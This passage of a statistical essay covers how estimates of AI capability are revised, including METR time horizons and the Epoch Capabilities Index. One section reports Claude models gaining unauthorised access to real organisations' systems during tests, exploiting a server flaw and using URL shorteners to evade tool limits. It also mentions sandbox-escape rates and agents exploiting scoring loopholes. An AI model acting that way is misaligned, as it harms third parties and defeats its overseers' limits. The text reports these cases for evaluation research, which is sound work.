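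These results show that averaging helps to compare datasets, but it may not give a better estimate for a particular checkpoint, because some of the variation it removes may be real. *MaP* distinguishes two sources of variation. Parameter instability means that training may leave a checkpoint's weights in an unusually good or bad state for a short time. Evaluation instability means that the same weights can get different scores, for example because the model samples its answers randomly. Someone judging a dataset would like to remove both, but someone who has deployed the checkpoint needs an estimate that keeps the effect of parameter instability, since users will experience it.

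Suppose that half of the error variance of 16 in the example actually comes from short-lived changes in the checkpoint and the other half from the test. The smoothed estimate of 64 then describes the general level of the training run around the second checkpoint. To estimate the ability of the checkpoint itself, the evaluator should add back part of the gap between its score and that level:

$$m_{k|T} + \frac{D}{D+E}\,(y_k - m_{k|T})$$

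Here $D$ is the variance of the short-lived changes and $E$ is the variance of the test error. The second checkpoint scored 4 points below the general level, and half of that gap is probably real, so its estimated ability is 62. The same calculation would have given 60.5 before the third score, so the later evidence still raises the estimate, but by 1.5 points instead of 3. A developer comparing training recipes should use the general level of 64, while one deciding whether to keep running the second checkpoint should use 62.

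An evaluator can test for this kind of oversmoothing by adapting the method Landfried and Mocskos used for sport. They could set aside some questions at each checkpoint, compute smoothed and filtered estimates from the rest, and check which estimates better predict the results on the questions they set aside. If the smoother is removing real differences between checkpoints, its predictions will be less accurate.

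### Averaging scores and merging weights

A simple average over neighbouring checkpoints can work like a filter or a smoother, depending on which neighbours it includes. A trailing average of five scores uses a checkpoint and the four before it. A centred average uses the checkpoint, the two before it and the two after, so evaluators can calculate it only after two more tests. If the test errors are independent, both averages reduce the error variance to a fifth of $R$.

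The trailing average has a disadvantage when ability is changing. If ability rises by $b$ points per checkpoint, a trailing average of $N$ scores is too low by

$$\frac{b(N-1)}{2}$$

on average. With five scores and a rise of 2 points per checkpoint, the error is 4 points. A centred average has no such bias if the rise is steady, because the higher scores after the checkpoint balance the lower ones before it.

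*Signal and Noise* uses only trailing averages. Besides averaging the last few scores of a run, it compares models partway through training using an exponential moving average, which gives older scores progressively less weight. At almost every stage, this moving average was better than the latest score alone at predicting which model would finish ahead. These experiments show that earlier checkpoints can help evaluators assess later ones, as filtering assumes. They also indirectly support revising earlier estimates, because if checkpoint 19 is informative about checkpoint 20 due to their similarity, the reverse is also true.

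*MaP* averages the models' weights instead of their scores. At training step $T$, it combines the latest checkpoint's weights $\theta_T$ with those of the previous $N-1$ checkpoints:

$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\theta_{T-i}$$

The researchers test this merged model but continue training from the original one. They argue that if the random variations in the weights are roughly independent, merging divides their variance by $N$. They measure stability with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if scores rise and fall at random. Merging four checkpoints increased tau from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, and from 0.07 to 0.39 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tau fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Because tau is higher when scores improve steadily, a method that hid a real setback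 could also increase it.

Merging creates a new model, so it does not estimate the ability of an old checkpoint. The score of a model with averaged weights generally differs from the average of the original models' scores, and it can be higher than all of them. The paper likens merging to lowering the learning rate, the size of the training steps, towards the end of a run, which developers do because it improves the model. Including later checkpoints in the merge would not solve this problem. If a company has deployed the second checkpoint, testing a merged model measures a model that the company's users have never used.

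### Trends across releases

Public releases may not share any weights, so an evaluator may prefer to assume that ability follows a trend over time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this with METR's data on the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR itself first estimates each model's time horizon from its successes and failures. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR then fits a line to the logarithms of these horizons by release date, so a new model can change the line but not the estimated horizons of earlier models.

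The post instead estimates task difficulty, AI model ability and the trend in ability over release dates together. Each task's difficulty depends on how long people take to complete it, plus a random component. The trend acts as a prior on each AI model's ability. Results from later models can therefore change the estimates for earlier ones, either by changing the estimated trend or by changing the estimated difficulty of the tasks. The post concentrates on forecasts and does not report how large these revisions are.

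A trend model can lower an early estimate that a random-walk model would raise. The straight line fitted earlier to the scores of 50, 52 and 64 passes through 48.3 at the first checkpoint. If the evaluator assumes that abilities scatter around this line with a variance of 16, equal to that of the test error, the first checkpoint's estimate is halfway between the line and its score of 50, at 49.2.

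The post fits four trend shapes to data that include models up to GPT-5.2. In the linear trend, time horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic trend allows this growth to accelerate, the power-law trend can speed up or slow down, and the saturating trend levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The average predicted date for a time horizon of 125 years is July 2032 with the linear trend and December 2029 with the quadratic one, while the saturating trend almost never reaches it.

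This disagreement matters less for revising old estimates, because the four curves nearly coincide over the period the data cover. Any of them would pull an old model's estimate towards much the same value. But all four are smooth, and when the post adds METR's older data, models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. Near such a break, the trend can pull estimates towards a path that the models did not follow.

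The post's most striking change to an old model's figure comes mainly from how it treats task difficulty and has little to do with later models. METR had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability. The post estimates 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random. The second figure is lower because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones reduce the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. In a reply, a statistician who works with METR described another Bayesian analysis that also averages over tasks of varying difficulty, but whose 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. The statistician suggested that the post overstates the variation in difficulty because the human completion times for some tasks are only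 rough estimates.

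## The case for revising only when the measurement changes

The disagreement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon was about how to interpret that model's own results. An evaluator could choose to revise old estimates only for reasons of this kind, such as a better test, a corrected score or new evidence of how the old model behaved. A newer model's success would not be a reason to revise, because it affects the old estimate only through the transition model.

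In the three-checkpoint example, this evaluator would keep the first checkpoint's estimate at 62 after the later checkpoints score 60 and 73. Suppose they then test the first checkpoint on 150 new questions and it scores 66. Combining this with the earlier estimate gives 63.3. The variance falls to 5.33, as low as smoothing a long run would make it. Unlike smoothing, the retest is equally informative whatever the transition variance $Q$ is.

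Keeping trends out of the estimates also makes it possible to study trends afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates model capabilities without using release dates. When its researchers plotted the results against time, the leading models had improved by about 0.55 units a year. The best-fitting break in the trend came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69. If they had assumed a trend when estimating the capabilities, some of the apparent steadiness would have come from that assumption, and smoothing could have blurred the break. (The break itself is uncertain, since their method raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations that contained no acceleration.)

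### METR's revised time horizons

METR models an AI agent's chance of completing a task, usually one in software, as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_a(\log h_a - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task, and $h_a$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta_a$ sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h_a$ and $\beta_a$ to each agent's results separately, so testing GPT-5 cannot change the estimate of GPT-4's horizon.

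In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

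METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the oldest of these models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon dropped from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but the new estimate for GPT-4 1106, 3.6 minutes, is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The additional long tasks also made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper confidence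 limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR does not regard all of these changes as corrections, because it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean the suite now measures a slightly different quantity. If the added tasks that take people a few minutes happened to be unusually hard for AI agents, GPT-4's horizon would fall even if the old figure had been a good estimate for the old mix of tasks. METR accepts this change in what the suite measures because it considers the new suite better overall. But the drop by half in GPT-4's horizon does not show that METR had overrated the model by that much.

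An evaluator can separate some of these effects by changing one thing at a time, as in the four-series decomposition of output gap revisions. METR did this for its software change from Vivaria to Inspect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. In the opposite order, changing the software subtracts 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. All four estimates have wide confidence intervals, so some of the differences between them are noise. METR attributes most of the revisions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

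METR has since changed its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update from November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. We would learn something new about an old model by running it on these tasks, but the result would be a poor replacement for its 2025 horizon because the tasks require different skills.

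#### Corrections without new runs

An evaluator can also revise old estimates without rerunning any models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its current estimates and a list of updates, records one such correction on 3 March 2026. The page also offers the original series alongside version 1.1.

The mistake was a penalty on $\beta_a^2$ in the fitting procedure, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Suppose a strong agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50 percent at 4 hours with a slope of 1, but at 4.7 hours with a slope of 0.9. For a weak agent that completes 20 percent of one-hour tasks, the flatter slope lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to 12.9. The penalty therefore tended to overstate the horizons of strong agents and understate those of weak ones. METR reports that removing it lowered recent models'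 horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less.

Human completion times are another possible source of revisions. METR usually takes the average time of the people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If errors in human times affect all tasks similarly, they change every model's horizon by a similar factor, so they affect estimates of what one model can do more than estimates of the rate of progress.

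#### The cost of separate fits

Fitting each model separately keeps new models' results from changing old estimates, but it also discards information. METR compared several statistical models by how well they predicted held-out results. For each test, it left out one agent's results on one family of similar tasks, fitted the statistical model to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The version with one slope for all agents predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than useful information.

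In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs using item-response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from how well the test-takers do on it. The results suggest that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, whereas METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

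If METR adopted either method, a new model's results could change the common slope or the estimated relation between human time and difficulty, and so change old models' horizons. Someone who opposes all such changes would have to accept less accurate estimates.

### Joint refits in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI already lets new models' results change old models' figures. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Epoch AI currently reports it for 264 models, using 59 benchmarks. The index follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

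$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by least squares, so it warns that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed".

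For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty fixed at 0. An earlier model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. The inverse of $\sigma$ converts these scores to log-odds of 1 and −1. A capability of 1 for the model and a difficulty of 2 for the hard benchmark fit both values exactly.

A later model then scores 82 and 62 percent, or 1.5 and 0.5 in log-odds. Its two scores are only 1 unit apart, compared with 2 for the earlier model, so the hard benchmark now looks easier. Least squares on the log-odds averages the two gaps and gives a difficulty of 1.5 for the hard benchmark. The earlier model's 27 percent on that benchmark now implies a capability of only 0.5. Averaging this with the 1 implied by the easy benchmark gives 0.75.

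Other results from the later model would have had different effects:

| Later model's score on the easy benchmark | Its score on the hard benchmark | Estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark | Earlier model's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | Not yet tested | 2 | 1 |
| 82% | 62% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 62% | 38% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 82% | 38% | 2 | 1 |
| 82% | 18% | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The change in the earlier model's estimate depends on how far apart the later model's two scores are. A clearly stronger later model can lower the estimate, raise it or leave it unchanged, unlike under a random walk. The calculation doesn't use the order of release, so the result would be the same if the second model were older than the first but Epoch had only just tested it.

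Epoch's actual fit uses percentages instead of log-odds, also estimates the slopes, and includes a small penalty on large values. Fitting the percentages directly would lower the earlier model's capability to about 0.84 instead of 0.75, even with the slopes fixed at 1. A model with scores near 100 percent would have very little influence, because large differences in capability hardly change its score.

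#### Fixing the scale

Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale's zero point. They cannot determine the size of a unit either, because doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixes both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and says it may reconsider these reference points.

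The choice of anchor affects which estimates appear to change. In the two-benchmark example, the earlier model's estimate fell from 1 to 0.75 because the easy benchmark was fixed at 0. An evaluator who fixed the model at 1 would report that the easy benchmark's difficulty had risen to 0.25. The gap between the model and the benchmark is 0.75 either way. Similarly, the Chatbot Arena ratings mostly rose together, so the gaps between them changed less than the ratings did.

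With two reference models, a change in one can also stretch or compress the scale. The paper's original values are 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which would put o3 at 146.7 on the published scale. If a refit raised only GPT-5's original value, to 2.75, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition and o3 would drop to 144.9. If a company's safety policy set a threshold at 146, new results for GPT-5 could therefore move o3 from above the threshold to below it. Such a policy should name a dated version of the index.

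Some future revisions are partly predictable. The paper says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models do well on them yet. As later models improve, those estimates should fall, which could lower the capability estimates of earlier models that were tested on those benchmarks. Under the zero-expected-revision rule, an evaluator who can estimate this bias should correct for it now.

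### Corrected benchmarks and late evidence

A corrected benchmark is a clearer reason to revise an old score. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent in Tier 4. Epoch AI therefore rescales scores from that version so that the highest possible score is 100 percent. For Tiers 1 to 3 this means dividing by 0.57, so a model that scored 30 percent gets about 53 percent. The index uses the rescaled score only for models that have no result on the second version.

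Rescaling gives the right score on the sound problems if the model got no credit for the faulty ones, but it can't show whether the model's answer to a faulty problem was correct. If the only fault is a wrong answer key, an evaluator who kept the model's answers can regrade them. The evaluator can also regrade runs that exploited a loophole in the scoring. Before publishing a result, METR searches for runs in which an agent may have done this, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The same procedure could correct old results if someone discovers another loophole years later.

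A correction can also spread from one organisation's estimates to another's. Epoch includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so a change in METR's analysis can alter the index values of models METR never tested.

Running an old model at a second setting can bias its estimate upward. Where Epoch has results for several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, it takes the highest score on each benchmark. This is reasonable if the index should reflect the best a model can do. But if two settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the higher score will be 2.3 points too high on average.

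#### Finding old behaviour in the records

Sometimes the new evidence is a record of something an old model did that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. That set contained the fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

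Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

The rate of unsafe behaviour estimated from these findings depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 in 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 in 100 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them could not have broken into a real system.

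Searches of this kind also tend to raise estimates, since they can uncover missed incidents but seldom show that a known incident did not happen. If an evaluator thinks a search catches three quarters of incidents and the search finds three, the best estimate from the start is four.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious examples. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic publishes such reports separately from system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its tests. A reader who relied only on the original system card could miss evidence found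 later.

Incidents can also suggest new tests. Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack, while conceding that it was more likely to cause real harm. This result is better evidence of the model's judgement than the original incident, in which believing it was in a simulation could excuse the model's behaviour.

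### Difficulties in testing an old model again

An evaluator who revises estimates only through new measurements must be able to measure old models again. METR kept its old estimates for 19 models. Some were no longer publicly available, and others had been so far behind the best models at release that new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.

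To extend the new trend back before 2023, METR combined its old estimates for those three models with new estimates for later ones. The combined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. But GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 to 57 percent on the new suite, depending on the model version. If GPT-3.5's horizon would also have fallen, the combined series understates how fast horizons grew. METR could adjust GPT-3.5's estimate by the amount it found for GPT-4, but it would then be relying on another model's results.

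How to treat a score from a new scaffold depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. If a better scaffold lets an old model complete more tasks, the higher score is relevant to anyone deciding whether the model is safe to keep offering, because its users can get better scaffolds too. Someone measuring how much models have improved should use comparable scaffolds for old and new models. Otherwise, the old model's score will include gains from software that did not exist when the model came out.

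The model behind a version name may also have changed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge an agent's answers, and the agent gradually favoured the strategies that won. Liu measured how much the agent's final preferences on visual tasks changed when it started with preferences learned on text tasks, with 0 meaning no effect. In May 2026, the average over eight repetitions was 1.18. In June, the same procedure with the same named version gave exactly 0 in all eight.

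Liu attributes the change to a silent update by OpenAI, but the evidence for this is weak. Liu had reached the model through an intermediary, and a test through a different service on 27 June again gave a strong effect (0.99). A fault at the intermediary would explain the zeros at least as well. Under either explanation, someone retesting an old model can't be sure that the old model is the one answering.

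Repeating the original questions before asking new ones is a partial safeguard. If evaluators compare only total scores, each with an independent error of 4 points, a change would have to reach about 11 points to stand out clearly. Comparing the answers question by question can detect smaller changes because both runs use the same questions. Evaluators who have the model's weights can avoid the problem by running those weights themselves.

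### How later models still affect the result

Someone who rejects trends can defend a joint refit by saying that the later model's results are evidence about the test. In the two-benchmark example, the second model's results showed that the hard benchmark was easier than it had seemed, so the evaluator reinterpreted the first model's score without assuming that the two models had similar abilities.

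But the refit does assume that the same benchmarks are hard for both models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports exceptions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If the later model in the example scored 62 percent on the hard benchmark because its developer had trained it for that kind of problem, the benchmark would be no easier for the earlier model, and lowering that model's capability from 1 to 0.75 would be a mistake. A joint refit, like a smoother, therefore relies on an assumption about how models are related, and in both cases the assumption can be wrong.

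An evaluator could follow a stricter rule and never update a benchmark's difficulty after the first estimate, but this would preserve early mistakes. METR uses human completion times, which also keep other models' results out of the estimate, but these times are imprecise. For tasks without a measured time, METR's analysis suggests that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Later models also influence METR's results through the choice of tasks. METR wants more long tasks because the newest models can complete most of the existing ones, and changing the suite can alter the horizon of any model METR tests again.

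Even direct evidence of behaviour can depend on how closely two models are related. The January 2026 incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but customers use the released version. Someone who counts the incident as evidence about the released version is assuming that behaviour changed little between the two, which means assuming a transition model with a small $Q$.

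## How much a later checkpoint reveals about an earlier one

Evaluators who raise the first checkpoint's estimate because the third did well assume that the two have similar abilities, and the transition variance $Q$ expresses how similar. They can't observe $Q$ directly, so they have to estimate it from scores that also contain test error, or infer it from what they know about how the developer trained the models.

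### Estimating the transition variance

The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the $Q$ under which the recorded scores would have been most probable. The filter supplies everything the calculation needs, because each innovation $v_k$ should have variance $S_k$:

$$\log L(Q) = -\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(\log 2\pi S_k + \frac{v_k^2}{S_k}\right)$$

Raising $Q$ makes large innovations more probable and small ones less probable. For the worked example's scores of 64, 60 and 73, the best-fitting $Q$ is about 46, which corresponds to a typical change of 6.8 points between checkpoints instead of the assumed 2.8. But other values fit almost as well. The conventional 95 percent range, which is only rough with so few scores, runs from zero to about 1,340, corresponding to typical changes of 0 to 37 points. If the third score had been 65, the best-fitting $Q$ would have been zero, and the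 smoother would have estimated the same ability for all three checkpoints.

Expectation-maximisation reaches the same estimate in repeated rounds. The evaluator runs the smoother with a trial value of $Q$, then replaces that value with the average squared step between checkpoints:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big[(m_{k+1|T}-m_{k|T})^2 + P_{k+1|T} + P_{k|T} - 2\,G_k P_{k+1|T}\Big]$$

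The first round raises the value from 8 to 10.75, and further rounds move it towards 46. The variance terms are necessary because a smoothed path is flatter than the real one. Without them, the first round would give 5, and the evaluator would conclude that the checkpoints were more alike than assumed.

Ghahramani and Roweis, in *Learning Nonlinear Dynamical Systems using an EM Algorithm*, extended this method to curved relations between the property and the score. They note that their version does not estimate how uncertain the parameters are, unlike an older approach that includes the parameters in the filter's state. Their version also assumes that the property changes by the same rules throughout the record.

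Adding checkpoints improves the estimate of $Q$ slowly. If the true $Q$ is 8 and the evaluator knows $R$ exactly, the standard error is about 5 with 30 checkpoints. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value would take about 1,100 checkpoints. Chess statisticians could estimate how fast skill changes because they had millions of games, but an AI developer has perhaps a few dozen releases. The developer can pool several training runs that followed the same recipe, or at least report how the smoothed estimates change across the plausible values of $Q$.

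### The cost of missing a break

A single value of $Q$ describes typical steps but can be badly wrong for a break, a step where the model changes far more than usual.

Suppose the developer starts a new training stage between the second and third checkpoints of the example. The evaluator knows this and sets $Q$ to 392 for that step, allowing typical changes of about 20 points. The third score then provides almost no information about the second checkpoint, whose estimate moves only from 61 to 61.2. An evaluator who misses the new stage and keeps $Q$ at 8 would move the estimate to 64.

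The harm grows with the size of the jump. If the new stage raises ability by exactly $d$ points and the other assumptions hold, the ordinary smoother puts the second checkpoint too high by $d/4$ on average. The mean squared errors of the two estimates are

$$\text{filtered: } 8, \qquad \text{smoothed: } 5.5 + \frac{d^2}{16},$$

so smoothing makes the estimate worse once the jump exceeds about 6.3 points. With a 20-point jump, the smoothed estimate has a typical error of 5.5 points, against 2.8 for the filtered one. The smoother still reports a standard deviation of 2.4.

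Allowing for a break that did not happen is a smaller mistake than missing a real one. It raises the typical error from 2.4 points to 2.8, because the estimate stays close to its filtered value. A large $Q$ is therefore safer when the evaluator is unsure about a step.

### Where large changes come from

Within one pretraining run, the developer may change the mix of training data or lower the learning rate. Scores often improve faster afterwards for the same amount of training, so checkpoints on either side of the change can differ more than their spacing suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency (the same performance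 with a twelfth of the computing power), and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. These were separate models trained on different years' data, so the figures do not give a value of $Q$ for a change of data within a run. They do suggest that an evaluator who checks only whether two models share an architecture could miss a more important difference in their training data.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, can change a model even more. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of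 the difference came from reinforcement learning. The two models came out eleven months apart, while a 22-point gain would take almost four years at 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI gives for models without step-by-step reasoning.

The right $Q$ between these two models therefore depends on the property being estimated. It is close to zero for pretraining loss and very large for the ability to complete difficult tasks. o3's success suggests that more post-training could have drawn stronger abilities from a base model like GPT-4o's. This matters to anyone worried about what others could do with the old weights, but it is weak evidence about what GPT-4o could do as released.

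#### Branching model families

Release order can also misrepresent how models are related. Two releases may be separate branches from one base model, in which case the later one did not develop from the earlier one. If the third checkpoint in the example branched off from the first, with $Q$ still 8 for each step, the estimates change:

| Checkpoint | Filtered estimate | Smoothed, third follows second | Smoothed, third branches from first |
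|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 63 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 61 | 64 | 62.5 |

The third score now gives the evaluator more information about the first checkpoint and less about the second, because the second and third checkpoints are related only through their common ancestor. The same equations work on a family tree if the developer discloses it.

#### Lost abilities and trained-out behaviour

An update can also remove abilities. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for questions that the old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. For example, the old version of Alibaba's Qwen named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved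 between 43 and 125 problems. Their successors failed on 10 to 17 of these, which was at least 8 percent for every update.

Each model gave one answer per question, so some of these losses may be borderline cases that would come out differently on another attempt. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's difficulty with a question did not fully explain the losses, and no single warning sign predicted them across tasks and updates. The new model's confidence predicted losses best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often.

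A random walk in overall ability can allow for losses in particular abilities if gains elsewhere outweigh them. It is less suitable for a narrow ability, such as solving one type of security problem. If a later model has lost that ability, or its developer has trained it to refuse, its low score will pull down the estimate for an earlier model that had the ability.

Rates of unsafe behaviour could change just as abruptly. Suppose a model reaches outside its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, in 40 percent of test scenarios. The developer trains against this behaviour, and the next release does it in 3 percent.

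A smooth path between these releases would be misleading. If an evaluator worked in log-odds, had no prior opinion and set $Q$ to half of $R$, as in the worked example, the smoother would lower the first release's estimate from 40 percent to about 16 percent. With many test scenarios, a realistic $R$ would be much smaller, and so would the revision. But the transition model would still be wrong in principle, because developers have a strong reason to train against a dangerous behaviour after measuring it. A low rate in the next model may be a response to the high rate in the previous one, so it gives no reason to think the earlier measurement was too high.

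### Changes in the speed of progress

Besides single jumps, the typical size of a step can change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on these three. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also progressed two to three times as fast as other models.

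The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning has not focused on the test's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Measures that show progress speeding up can still differ on when it happened. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, argues that the break in Epoch's index was a break in OpenAI's progress. Anthropic's models showed no speedup in 2024 but had one of similar size, about twofold, in late 2025. The data for individual companies are sparse, but if this reading is right, an evaluator who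 fits one trend to all companies will misdate the break for most of them.

A larger change has appeared in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka), so lower is better. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

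The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions concerns that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact and that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts the first concern but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample was small.

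An evaluator revising estimates also needs to know whether the change was a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the improvements from those years then arrived together in a model from about March 2026. Under this explanation, the evaluator needs a large $Q$ at one step, or perhaps a few, before progress returns to roughly its old pace. If progress has become permanently faster, the evaluator also needs a new average rate of improvement for every later step.

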